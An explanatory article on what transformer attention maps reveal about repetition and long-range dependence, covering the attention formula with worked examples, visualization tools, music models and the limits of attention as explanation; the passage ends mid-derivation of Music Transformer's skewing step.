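# What attention maps show about repetition and long-range dependence in sequence models

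## Attention weights and the maps drawn from them

An attention map is a table of numbers showing how much each position in a sequence drew on every other position while a neural network processed the sequence. These networks, called sequence models, take in text, music, computer code or biological sequences such as proteins, and most current ones predict what comes next. The best known is the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* for machine translation. A transformer computes these numbers during every prediction, so a researcher can record and plot them with little extra work.

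### From tokens to predictions

A program cuts a transformer's input into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, before the model processes it. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. In piano music, it can be an event. *Music Transformer* (Huang, Vaswani and colleagues, 2018) used separate tokens for pressing a key, releasing it, loudness and the passing of time, so a minute of playing came to about 2,000 tokens. Most language models do next-token prediction, which means that they take the tokens so far and output a probability for each token in the vocabulary coming next. To generate text or music, a program picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

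Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector may hold hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

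A layer consists of a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, and attention. Only attention moves information between positions, so a transformer can use an earlier phrase only through attention. Attention has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices; the 2017 model had eight per layer. Vaswani and colleagues join the heads' results end to end and multiply them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying each head's result by its own slice of that matrix, and adding the products to the stream, gives the same answer. Heads are therefore independent within a layer, which makes it reasonable to draw one map for each.

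### The attention formula

From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between queries and keys sets the weights, and the values are what the head gathers. With the queries stacked as the rows of a table Q, and the keys and values likewise in K and V, the formula is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

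where d is the length of a query or key vector (64 in the 2017 model). The product QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up. Dividing by √d gives the attention score. Vaswani and colleagues included the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d and so a typical size of √d. Scores that large would push the softmax into a region where training gets almost no signal.

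The softmax turns each row of scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here s is a score, and A_ij is the weight on position j in the output for position i. The table A of these weights is the attention map. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and each row sums to 1. Multiplying A by V gives a weighted sum of the values for each position.

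One more device matters for models that predict the next token. In training such a model receives whole sequences at once, and without a barrier each position could simply read off the token it has to predict. The causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly 0. The upper right half of the map is then empty. (Terms vary: Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, use "attention score" for the weight and "logit" for the number before the softmax.)

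### One head on four tokens

The sequence A B A B might be two notes played twice. Suppose a head has d = 4, and its query and key are both (2, 0, 0, 0) for A and both (0, 2, 0, 0) for B. The dot product of an A query and an A key is 2 × 2 = 4, and dividing by √d = 2 gives a score of 2. An A query and a B key have a score of 0.

For the fourth token, a B, the scores against the four positions are 0, 2, 0 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39, 1 and 7.39, which add up to 16.78, and division gives weights of 0.06, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.44. The second token is also a B, but the mask leaves it only two positions to attend to. Its scores are 0 and 2, and its weights 0.12 and 0.88. The whole map looks like this, with each row showing where one position attends:

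| | A (1) | B (2) | A (3) | B (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (1)** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B (2)** | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| **A (3)** | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0 |
| **B (4)** | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

Let the values be single numbers, 10 for A and 20 for B. The head's result at position 4 is 0.06 × 10 + 0.44 × 20 + 0.06 × 10 + 0.44 × 20 = 18.8. At position 3 it is 10.6. At position 1 it is 10, because the first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1 whatever the score. In a real model the values are vectors, and the model multiplies the result by the head's output matrix before adding it to the residual stream. Real transformers also use information about position, which this example leaves out.

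### Reading a map

Each row shows how one position divided its weight, and each column shows how much weight one token received from itself and later positions. Columns need not sum to 1. In the example, the first column sums to 1.65 and the last to 0.44, partly because the mask gives early tokens more rows in which to receive weight.

A diagonal line means that many positions attend the same number of steps back. In the example, the third token gives a weight of 0.47 to the first, and the fourth gives 0.44 to the second. Both attend two steps back, which is the length of the repeated unit. A longer repetition would extend the line. But some heads attend a fixed number of steps back whatever the tokens are. Cheng and colleagues found diagonal lines from such heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. Some were at offsets of 0, 1 and 2 tokens, and others, in different heads, were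 at offsets of more than 500. Lines of this kind persisted on randomly generated prompts. A single map of A B A B is therefore not enough to tell whether a head matches content or goes by position. If the input is changed to A B C A B C, a head that matches content will attend three steps back, while one that goes by position will still attend two steps back.

A vertical stripe means that many later positions attend to one token. Yang, Wang and colleagues call this re-access in *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026). The token is often the first in the sequence and acts as an attention sink, which receives much of the head's weight but contributes little content. Yang and colleagues contrast these regular maps with those of retrieval heads, which attend to and copy from a relevant passage far back in a long input. A retrieval head's weight jumps around the context with no visible regularity,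 so a head with a messy map may still be important. One head can also combine shapes. Some of the maps grouped in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) have both a bright band near recent tokens and vertical lines on individual tokens.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

The attention formula contains two separable operations. The query and key matrices determine where a head attends, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head takes from a position and writes into the stream. An attention map shows only the outcome of the QK circuit. In the four-token example, setting both values to 0 leaves the map unchanged, although the head's result becomes 0 at every position.

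Elhage and colleagues describe an error in one-layer models that follows from this split. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at". Its output then depends only on "keep", so it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in both places, which also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. The attention map doesn't show this error, because the head attends to the right word each time.

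Elhage and colleagues justify treating the circuits separately by proposing to run a model twice, recording the attention weights on the first run and holding them fixed on the second. In an attention-only transformer, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens. The circuits are harder to separate in deep models because one head's output can change the queries and keys of heads in later layers.

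### Recurring structure and long-range dependence

Recurring structure is any pattern that repeats in a sequence, exactly or with changes. In music, the pattern may be a motif (a few notes), a phrase, or a whole section such as a chorus, and a piece usually has repetition at several of these levels. In text and code, the pattern is often a string, such as a name, a quotation or a variable.

Long-range dependence is broader than repetition because it includes any case where the token at one position depends on something much earlier, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one. *L²M* (2025) measures it with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one part of a text reduces uncertainty about another. The two parts can be single tokens a given distance apart or adjacent stretches of text. This dependence is a property of the data, so it can differ from a model's attention distance,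 which is the average number of positions back that a head attends.

Exact repeats of unusual material are a small part of ordinary prose. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) found that 1.7% of the tokens in a 16-million-token sample of educational web text completed a rare two-token sequence already present in the same context. For about a sixth of these, the earlier occurrence was 512 or more tokens back, so a model could handle distant repeats badly and still score well on average.

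A recurrent network, the older kind of sequence model, reads one token at a time and updates a state of fixed size. Huang and colleagues observe that it has to learn to store in advance whatever it will need later. Attention can reach any earlier position directly. According to Vaswani and colleagues, a signal travelling between the two ends of a sequence of n tokens takes on the order of n steps in a recurrent layer, but a constant number in an attention layer. However, the number of attention scores grows with the square of the sequence length, and the number of stored keys and values also grows with the length.

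Newer recurrent designs try to avoid that drawback. Linear attention drops the softmax and adds each key and value into one fixed-size table that later queries read. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained four designs of this family and a softmax model under matched conditions. The fixed-state models trailed the softmax model most when a rare token reappeared after the same preceding token, at least 512 tokens after its first mention. In those cases, their prediction loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher. A difference of 0.69 nats corresponds to halving the probability of the correct token. When the preceding token was different, the gap at that distance was only 0.02 to 0.20 nats. Softmax attention therefore helps most when an exact cue points to a distant position. Limited storage explains only part of the gap. A single fixed-state layer trained only on recall retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a context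 of 16,000 tokens, and repeating sentences in the language model's training text also improved its recall.

Many recent models combine attention with recurrence; Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave two such hybrids a context, then kept either the stored keys and values or the recurrent state and discarded the other. The models retained 64 to 98% of their accuracy at looking up exact items with the keys and values alone, and none with the state alone. When instructed to answer in a certain language, they retained 70 to 80% of their accuracy with the state alone and about 1% with the keys and values alone. Deleting half of a model's memory is unnatural, but pairing the keys and values from one ordinary context with the state from another produced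 the same division. A hybrid's attention maps therefore cover the lookup but omit what the recurrent layers carry.

### Self-similarity matrices

Music analysts were visualizing repetition well before transformers existed. *Music Boundary Detection using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) credits Jonathan Foote with introducing the self-similarity matrix to music analysis in 1999. *Automatic Music Summarization via Similarity Analysis* (Cooper and Foote, 2002) builds one by dividing a recording into ten short frames per second and representing the sound of each frame as a vector. For every pair of frames, it computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is high when the frames sound alike, and makes the brightness of the corresponding cell proportional to that value.

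In a self-similarity matrix, the main diagonal is brightest because each frame is most similar to itself. The matrix is symmetric because frame 10 resembles frame 50 exactly as much as frame 50 resembles frame 10. Uniform passages appear as bright squares on the diagonal. Repeats appear as stripes or rectangles away from it, at a distance equal to the time between the repetitions. In the matrix for the first movement of Vivaldi's *Spring*, the opening theme returns at 72 and 190 seconds. Müller and Clausen, in *Transposition-Invariant Self-Similarity Matrices*, read repeats off the diagonals in the same way and adapted the method for passages that return in another key.

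Huang and colleagues describe self-attention as a generalisation of self-similarity. A self-similarity matrix applies the same projection to both members of a pair, whereas attention uses one projection for queries and another for keys. The head in the four-token example had identical queries and keys, so its scores before masking form a self-similarity matrix. If only the query for B changes, to (2, 0, 0, 0), B scores 2 against A, while A still scores 0 against B, and the fourth row of the map becomes 0.44, 0.06, 0.44, 0.06. The scores are no longer symmetric, and each B attends mostly to the As, which it does not resemble. Induction heads depend on this ability to attend to dissimilar tokens, because they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it.

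Self-similarity matrices and attention maps are similar enough that *Generating Music with Structure Using Self-Similarity as Attention* (2024) uses a piece's self-similarity matrix directly as the attention of a music generator. The generator's output reproduced the large blocks of the matrix better than the small ones. But a bright cell in a self-similarity matrix means that two moments sound alike, which a listener can check, while one in an attention map means that one head in one model gave weight to that position.

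### Plausible and faithful explanations

A map records where a head attended. Researchers dispute how far that tells us why the model produced its output.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its output. Suppose a map shows a bright line from the second chorus of a song back to the first. As an explanation of why the model wrote the second chorus, the line is plausible because a musician would expect that connection. It is faithful only if the model relied on the first chorus in writing the second.

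Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented tool that highlights random content words whenever a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who use the tool make better decisions because they trust the model more when the highlighting looks sensible, yet the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They therefore hold that human judgement of an explanation's quality cannot test its faithfulness. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) accordingly classes attention maps as observational evidence, which is good for forming hypotheses that a researcher then has to test by changing something inside the model.

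Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so somebody can always find an input on which it fails. There is still no agreed way to measure degrees of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open problem, because existing tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks or models.

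## Ways of displaying the attention of each head

A table of attention weights is hard to read when the input has hundreds of tokens, so researchers usually draw it as a heat map. Each cell represents one weight and is shaded by the weight's size. A heat map includes every weight and makes diagonals and stripes easy to see. But the tokens fit along the edges only when the input is short, and a long input produces more cells than the screen has pixels. A minute of piano music encoded as 2,000 tokens, for example, gives 4 million cells, about twice the number of pixels on a 1920 × 1080 screen. The drawing program then has to merge neighbouring cells, and a diagonal one cell wide may become too faint to see.

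### Lines and thumbnails

Drawing attention as lines between two copies of the text keeps the words visible. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) adapts an earlier tool of this kind to GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which reads a text in both directions. In the head view, the attending tokens are on the left and the tokens they attend to are on the right. The colour of a line identifies the head, and its thickness reflects the weight. For "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", one head in GPT-2 connects every word to the word before it, while another spreads its weight fairly evenly over the earlier words. For a whole paragraph, the lines cross and overlap. Selecting a single token makes its lines easier to read but hides the overall pattern.

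Vig's model view is a grid of thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. It helps readers find heads worth a closer look. In GPT-2, it showed that many heads in the early layers attend based on position and that many heads put all their weight on the first token (an attention sink). Vig interpreted the second pattern as a null response, which a head gives when the text lacks whatever the head responds to. The thumbnails are too small to show words, and each grid covers only one input. The grid also grows with the model. The small GPT-2 has 144 heads, whereas the largest of the three StarCoder2 code models in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* has 1,920.

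The neuron view shows how one token's attention weights arise. It displays the token's query, the key of every other token, the entry-by-entry products of query and key, the dot products and the result of the softmax. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose weights faded with distance, a pattern whose source would not be visible in a heat map. The queries were almost identical for every token except the first, so the weights hardly depended on the words, and a few of the 64 entries accounted for most of the fading.

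### Lines over a piano roll

For music, a piano roll can show attention between notes instead of words. It plots each note as a bar, with time running from left to right and pitch from bottom to top. Dinculescu and Vaswani (2018), in *Visualizing Music Self-Attention*, built an interactive piano roll for Music Transformer, and Huang and colleagues used similar pictures in their paper on the model. Lines run from a note to the earlier notes it attends to, coloured by head and thicker for larger weights. The tool works on music that the model is generating and on existing pieces, where a user can compare the lines with a music-theory analysis of the structure. *Visualizing Music Transformer*, a web page from Magenta, the Google music project behind the model, has versions for Bach chorales and piano performances. Its "duo" mode compares regular attention with relative attention, in which the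 attention score depends partly on the distance between two positions.

A musician can see at once whether a line joins two statements of the same motif. The distance in tokens is harder to judge, because the length of a line measures time. A fast passage has more tokens per second, so a line across two seconds of it may span more tokens than a line across five seconds of slow music. In Music Transformer's encoding of performances, the tokens for loudness and the passing of time are not notes, so they have no bars of their own.

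*MusicViz* (Loh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent tool that draws weighted arcs between notes on a piano roll combined with staff notation. The tool is meant to help musicians grasp the model's "thought process". That assumes the arcs are faithful to the model as well as plausible, which the drawing can't establish.

### Following attention across layers

All these displays treat each head separately, although information may pass through several layers before it affects the output. *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) links the layers, for versions of BERT that classify sentence pairs, for example by whether the second sentence answers a question in the first. BERT bases its classification on a special token added to the input. The display puts the last layer's version of this token in the centre, surrounded by a ring of the tokens it attends to, then a ring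 of the tokens those attend to, and so on back to the first layer. Two tokens are linked if at least one head's attention weight between them exceeds a threshold the user can adjust.

The display uses colour to compare the original BERT with a copy fine-tuned (trained further) on the task. In one example, selecting the question word "what" shows a path to the answer in the fine-tuned model but not in the original. DeRose and colleagues regard several paths between two tokens as strong evidence of influence. That seems too strong a claim, because only one of a layer's 12 heads has to pass the threshold, a weight just above it counts as much as a weight near 1, and the display leaves out the values and the feed-forward networks. (Attention rollout, a related numerical method, multiplies the maps of successive layers together.) All seven crowdsourced participants thought the fine-tuned model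 attended better to relevant details, but their agreement is evidence only of plausibility.

### Queries and keys from many inputs

A head may look specialised on one sentence but behave differently on another, so *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plotted queries and keys from 200 sentences together, about 10,000 points for each head. It reduces the 64-entry vectors to two or three dimensions with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. PCA (principal component analysis) keeps the directions in which the points vary most, while t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep neighbouring points together.

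In a plot of queries and keys, each query should lie near the keys it matches. Raw vectors often don't plot this way, because the queries may form one cluster and the keys another. Yeh and colleagues correct the plot with two changes that don't affect the attention weights. First, they add the same vector v to all keys. This adds the constant q·v to every score in the row of query q, which doesn't change the softmax output. Second, they multiply all queries by a number c and divide all keys by c, which leaves the dot products unchanged. After these steps, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.94 for BERT and −0.79 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that closer pairs always have larger dot products.

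Heads that attend by position produced plots with recognisable shapes. In one spiral-shaped plot from BERT, each token attended to the next one. But each plot pools all the sentences, so a query may lie beside a key it can't attend to, because the key comes from another sentence or, in GPT-2, from a later position. The plots also leave out the values. Reducing the dimensions distorts distances, and one expert whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed asked how to know whether to trust the picture.

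### HeadVis

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these displays in a tool that Anthropic released in May 2026. The tool starts with a scatter plot in which each point is a head and the user chooses what the axes and colours measure. One option is entropy, which is 0 when a head puts all its weight on one token and highest when it spreads the weight evenly. Another is the induction score, the average weight that a head gives, in ordinary text, to the token an induction head would attend to. The score counts only exact token matches, so it can miss a head that matches words by sound or meaning.

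Clicking on a head in HeadVis brings up the examples on which it attends most strongly. Each token is coloured by the largest weight it gives to any other token, and hovering over the token shows where that weight goes. This display takes up one line of text, whereas a heat map needs a square grid, but it hides all but the largest weight until the user points at a token.

A further panel shows projections of the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs, so it does take the values into account. Separate clusters suggest that the head has several unrelated functions. Luger and colleagues use the panel to form hypotheses rather than test them, because the directions in which vectors vary most need not be the ones that affect the score.

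For a chosen pair of tokens, HeadVis can also break down the score by feature. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, found by a sparse dictionary method, that tends to stand for one recognisable thing. If the vector at the attending position is approximately a sum of features f₁, f₂, … and the vector at the other position a sum of features g₁, g₂, …, then, leaving position information aside, the score is approximately

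$$s \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{a}\sum_{b}\,(W_Q f_a)\cdot(W_K g_b)$$

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the largest terms suggest why the head matched these two tokens. A similar sum for the OV circuit relates features at the attended token to features in the output. The breakdown covers one score at a time, so it can't show how tokens compete for weight in the softmax.

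Anthropic's open release, the *headvis* repository, omits some features that Anthropic uses internally, including typing in a new text to see a head's attention on it and ranking all heads by the weight they give to a chosen token pair. The interface works, but the programs that should compute the data and answer live requests are only skeletons with detailed specifications, so users have to complete them. The specifications include text input, but no code implements it. Users also have to supply a trained dictionary for the feature breakdown. Anthropic does not maintain the repository and suggests having Claude write the missing parts.

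Most people will find it easier to use Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced on 9 June that the site had HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. On each page, orange lines link the selected token to the tokens it attends to, and grey lines link it to later tokens that attend to it. A finder lists the top heads in a model by a chosen metric; for Llama 3.3 70B, the metrics are induction, previous-token attention, entropy and self-attention. All the examples come from one text collection, so a head that responds mainly to material rare in it will have few informative examples.

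### Choices that change the picture

The same weights can look very different depending on a few display settings. Suppose a head gives five tokens the weights 0.90, 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The table shows how this row would look in five displays.

| Display | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear brightness | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Logarithmic brightness, from 0.001 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
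| First token hidden, the rest rescaled | – | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Only weights above 0.1 | 0.90 | – | – | – | – |
| Average with three heads that attend only to token 1 | 0.975 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

With linear brightness, a few large weights leave everything else nearly black. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* describes AP-MAE, a model that learns to fill in missing patches of attention maps. In an early version trained on raw weights, the filled-in patches were barely visible on a linear colour scale, but a logarithmic scale revealed that they were corrupted. A second model, trained on the logarithms of the weights, reconstructed the main patterns. Logarithmic colour preserves the order of the weights but makes small ones look important. In the invented row, token 2 appears more than half as bright as token 1, although it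 has a fifteenth of the weight.

Displays commonly hide the first token because it often acts as a sink. AttentionViz lets users hide it and rescales the other weights, which reveals patterns that the sink obscured. But a viewer who forgets the rescaling may, for example, read 0.60 where the original weight was 0.06. HeadVis skips the first row and column when it looks for the largest weights. In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself, so it would otherwise always have the maximum weight.

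Showing only weights above a threshold reduces clutter but can hide heads that spread their attention widely. When Yeh and colleagues drew every weight between the patches of an image, the result was often unreadable, so one of their displays keeps only weights above 0.1 and another only the strongest link. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens gives each of them 0.001, so none of its links appear at a threshold of 0.1, even though it may be computing a useful average of the whole context. Keeping the top two weights per token, as AttentionViz does in its scatter plots, would draw two lines per token for that head and wrongly suggest that its attention is concentrated there.

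Averaging over heads hides patterns that only a few heads show. If one head in 144 gives a distant token a weight of 0.8 and the others give it zero, the average is less than 0.006. The viewer in *Attention of a Kiss* (2025), built for artists working with a video generator, averages over all heads and layers by default but can also show each head separately.

The choice of examples probably matters most. Luger and colleagues report that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour over a broad range of text. The strongest examples can also mislead, because they leave out the head's more ordinary behaviour. HeadVis therefore sorts examples into ten bands by strength, so users can look through the weaker ones too. DeRose and colleagues describe example selection as a limitation of their tool, which offers only a simple list to browse.

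### Maps too large to store

Even the raw table is hard to obtain for long inputs. At 131,072 tokens, a common maximum for recent models, one head's map has 131,072², or about 17 billion, entries, which take up 34 GB at two bytes each. The causal mask makes half of these entries zero, but storing the other half for every head in a model with 1,000 heads would still take about 17 TB for a single input.

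Models avoid this problem by never storing the map. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a guide to its widely used Transformers library, explains that basic attention builds the full matrix in memory, while the optimised versions rearrange the calculation. To get maps from the library, a user has to switch to the basic version, called "eager", and accept its limits on sequence length.

FlashAttention, the best-known optimised method, processes the keys in blocks. For each query, it keeps a running total of the exponentials and a running sum of the weighted values, and discards each block's scores after use. Calculating a final weight requires the total for the whole row, which is available only after the last block, when most of the scores are gone. The head's output is still exact. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) notes that methods of this type are the default in vLLM and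 SGLang, two programs that companies use to run language models.

Blum and colleagues modified FlashAttention to save the large weights while it computes attention. Their version keeps a score if its share of the running total is above a threshold. The total can only grow, so each score's share can only shrink, and no weight that ends above the threshold is lost. A last pass removes the saved scores whose shares have fallen below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, each row can keep at most 100 weights, because the row sums to 1. For 131,072 tokens, that means at most about 13 million entries per head instead of 17 billion. However, like any thresholded map, the saved map is biased toward large weights, and it may be empty for a diffuse head.

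If only part of a map matters, recomputing just that part takes even less computation. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) does this in a safety filter for robots controlled by a model that takes in camera images and instructions. The filter saves the inputs to the attention layers during the normal run, then calculates the attention weights from the action tokens to the image patches in a single layer. This adds one small matrix multiplication and a softmax.

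Most published attention maps still cover short sequences, so few show the long distances where long-range dependence is most interesting. The AP-MAE maps cover 256 tokens, so they can't show attention reaching more than 255 positions back. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) calls interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge, and Luger and colleagues say that heads that often attend over long distances have been studied less.

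### Layers with partial maps or none

Many recent models save computation by restricting attention in some layers. In a sliding-window layer, each token can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens. *GatedFWA* (2025) describes how the fast kernels skip everything outside the window. With a window of 4,096 tokens, the map is a diagonal band that covers about 3% of the full square at 131,072 tokens. The rest of the map is empty by design, so it doesn't show whether attention to older tokens would have been useful. Information from those tokens can still travel forward through several layers.

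Sparse attention methods compute weights for only selected pairs of queries and keys. *The Sparse Frontier* (2025) tested several on inputs of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, at settings that computed as few as a twentieth of the pairs. One of them, Vertical-Slash, computes only selected columns and diagonals of the map, so a map drawn from a layer that uses it will show only vertical and diagonal lines. A cell may be blank even though full attention would have given that pair a large weight.

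State-space layers, of which Mamba is the best-known type, are recurrent and have no attention weights at all. Researchers can still work out how much each earlier token contributes to a given output. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) derives this for Mamba-2. At each step, the layer shrinks its old state and adds the new input. Writing out all the steps turns the output at position t into a weighted sum of the inputs so far. If the shrinking factor at step k is a single number aₖ between 0 and 1, the weight on the input at an earlier position j is

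$$M_{tj}=(a_{j+1}\,a_{j+2}\cdots a_t)\;\Delta_j\,(b_j\cdot c_t)$$

Here c acts like a query and b like a key, and Δ controls how strongly a token writes to the state. The product of the a's makes older tokens fade. With a = 0.99 at every step, a token 500 steps back keeps about 0.7% of its original strength. Without a softmax, the weights can be negative and the rows need not sum to 1, so a colour scale made for ordinary attention would misrepresent the weights.

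The number of such maps is another obstacle. *LaTIM* (2025) notes that the first version of Mamba has a separate map for every channel, or entry of the layer's vectors. A small model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of 1,024 channels, so one input produces 49,152 maps. Mamba-2 has fewer, but it remains unclear how to combine them into a single plot per layer. The formula also leaves out other parts of the layer, such as the gate that scales its output. According to *Differential Mamba* (2025), later work extended the calculation to nearly the whole Mamba block and to two other recurrent designs, RWKV and Griffin. Still, *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (October 2026) found that few studies had examined explanations of Mamba models in depth.

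It is easy to miscount the heads that have attention maps in a hybrid model. Lin and Chanin count 192 heads in Qwen3.5-0.8B, from 24 layers with 8 heads each. If the model follows its family's ratio of three recurrent layers to each attention layer, only 6 of those layers use softmax attention, and only 48 heads have maps in the ordinary sense.

Outsiders can't use any of these techniques on many of the most capable models. Drawing a map requires the model's parameters, or at least its queries and keys, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep private for their leading models. Luger and colleagues could study Claude Haiku 3.5 because they work at Anthropic. Their public demonstration includes some of its heads, with examples computed in advance, but visitors can't run their own text through them.

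## Reading single examples, from translation to piano music

The simplest way to use an attention map is to draw one for a single input and look for connections that make sense. Machine translation researchers did this before the transformer existed.

### Maps from machine translation

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, added attention to a recurrent network that translated English into French. Earlier networks of this kind compressed the whole sentence into one fixed-size vector, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. The new network kept a separate vector for every English word. Before producing each French word, it computed softmax weights over these vectors and used their weighted sum. A map of the weights has a column for each English word and a row for each French word.

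Bahdanau and colleagues published four maps, three of them for randomly chosen test sentences of 10 to 20 words. Most of the weight lay near the diagonal, because English and French put most words in a similar order. "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne", was an exception. The weight jumped ahead to "Area" for "zone", then moved back one word at a time for "économique" and "européenne". For the "l'" of "l'homme", the network gave weight to both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

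These four French maps look like word alignments, but the resemblance doesn't carry over to every language pair. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention weights with the output of fast-align, a statistical program that pairs up words in two languages. In five translation directions, the input word with the most weight matched fast-align's choice for 73 to 78% of output words. From German to English, the figure was 15%. In their German example, all the large weights are one position away from the expected word, yet the translations were good. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation, but they point out that the recurrent encoder mixes information from the whole sentence into each word's vector, so a neighbouring vector may have served just as well.

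The 2017 transformer paper also ends with a few maps. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention might make models easier to interpret, and showed examples from layer 5 of the 6 layers that process the input sentence. In the best known, several heads connect "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. A word can attend to later ones because these layers have no causal mask. The picture shows attention only from "making". Another shows two heads that attend sharply from "its" and seem to identify what the pronoun refers to. The captions include no reason for choosing these sentences and no count of how often the same heads behave this way elsewhere.

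### How Music Transformer encodes notes

Music is useful for studying long-range attention because a listener can hear when material returns. Before Music Transformer, the leading model of piano performances was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which worked with about 15 seconds of music, or 500 tokens. Huang and colleagues extended this to about a minute. They expected several stacked layers of attention to help the model capture repetition at several levels.

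The music was encoded in two ways. The piano performances, which came from an international competition, use a vocabulary of 388 tokens: 128 for pressing a key, 128 for releasing one, 100 for moving forward in time by 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and 32 for loudness. A regular grid at the same time resolution would have needed 6,000 to 18,000 tokens per minute instead of 2,000.

The encoding puts Bach's chorales, which are short hymns in four voices, on a regular grid. For each sixteenth note, it lists the soprano, alto, tenor and bass pitches in that order, then moves to the next sixteenth. The same voice one step earlier is therefore always four tokens back, and in four-beat bars, the same point in the previous bar is always 64 tokens back.

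### Adding distance to the attention score

The original transformer adds a signal for absolute position to each token's vector. For music, it often matters more how far apart two notes are than where they stand in the piece. Huang and colleagues therefore adopted relative attention, which Peter Shaw and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2018. Each head learns a vector e for every possible distance, and the dot product of this vector with the query becomes part of the score:

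$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}+S^{rel}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad S^{rel}_{ij}=q_i\cdot e_{j-i}$$

The added term includes the query, so the distance it favours can vary with the token. It could favour the token four back for a soprano note and the token three back for a bass note. The weight drawn on the map combines both terms, so you can't tell from a line whether a head matched two notes by content or by distance.

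The original method used too much memory for long pieces because it made a separate copy of the right distance vector for every pair of positions. This takes memory of order L²D for L tokens and vectors of length D, or 1.1 GB per head at 2,048 tokens. But there are only L different distances, so most of the copies are duplicates. Huang and colleagues instead multiplied the queries by a single table of L distance vectors, which needs memory of order LD, or 0.52 MB per head. They then moved the products to the right cells, a step they call skewing.

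Take three tokens. Let a, b and c stand for the first, second and third query, and let the subscript give the number of steps back, so that b₁ is the dot product of the second query with the vector for "one step back". Multiplying the queries by the table of distances gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} a_2 & a_1 & a_0\\ b_2 & b_1 & b_0\\ c_2 & c_1 & c_0\end{pmatrix}$$

Here each column stands for a distance. In the table of attention scores, each column has to stand for a position. The first token can attend only to itself, so a₀ belongs in the first column, and the second row should start with b₁ and b₀. Skewing achieves this by adding a column of zeros on the left, reading the numbers off row by row into a table with four rows of three, and deleting the top row:

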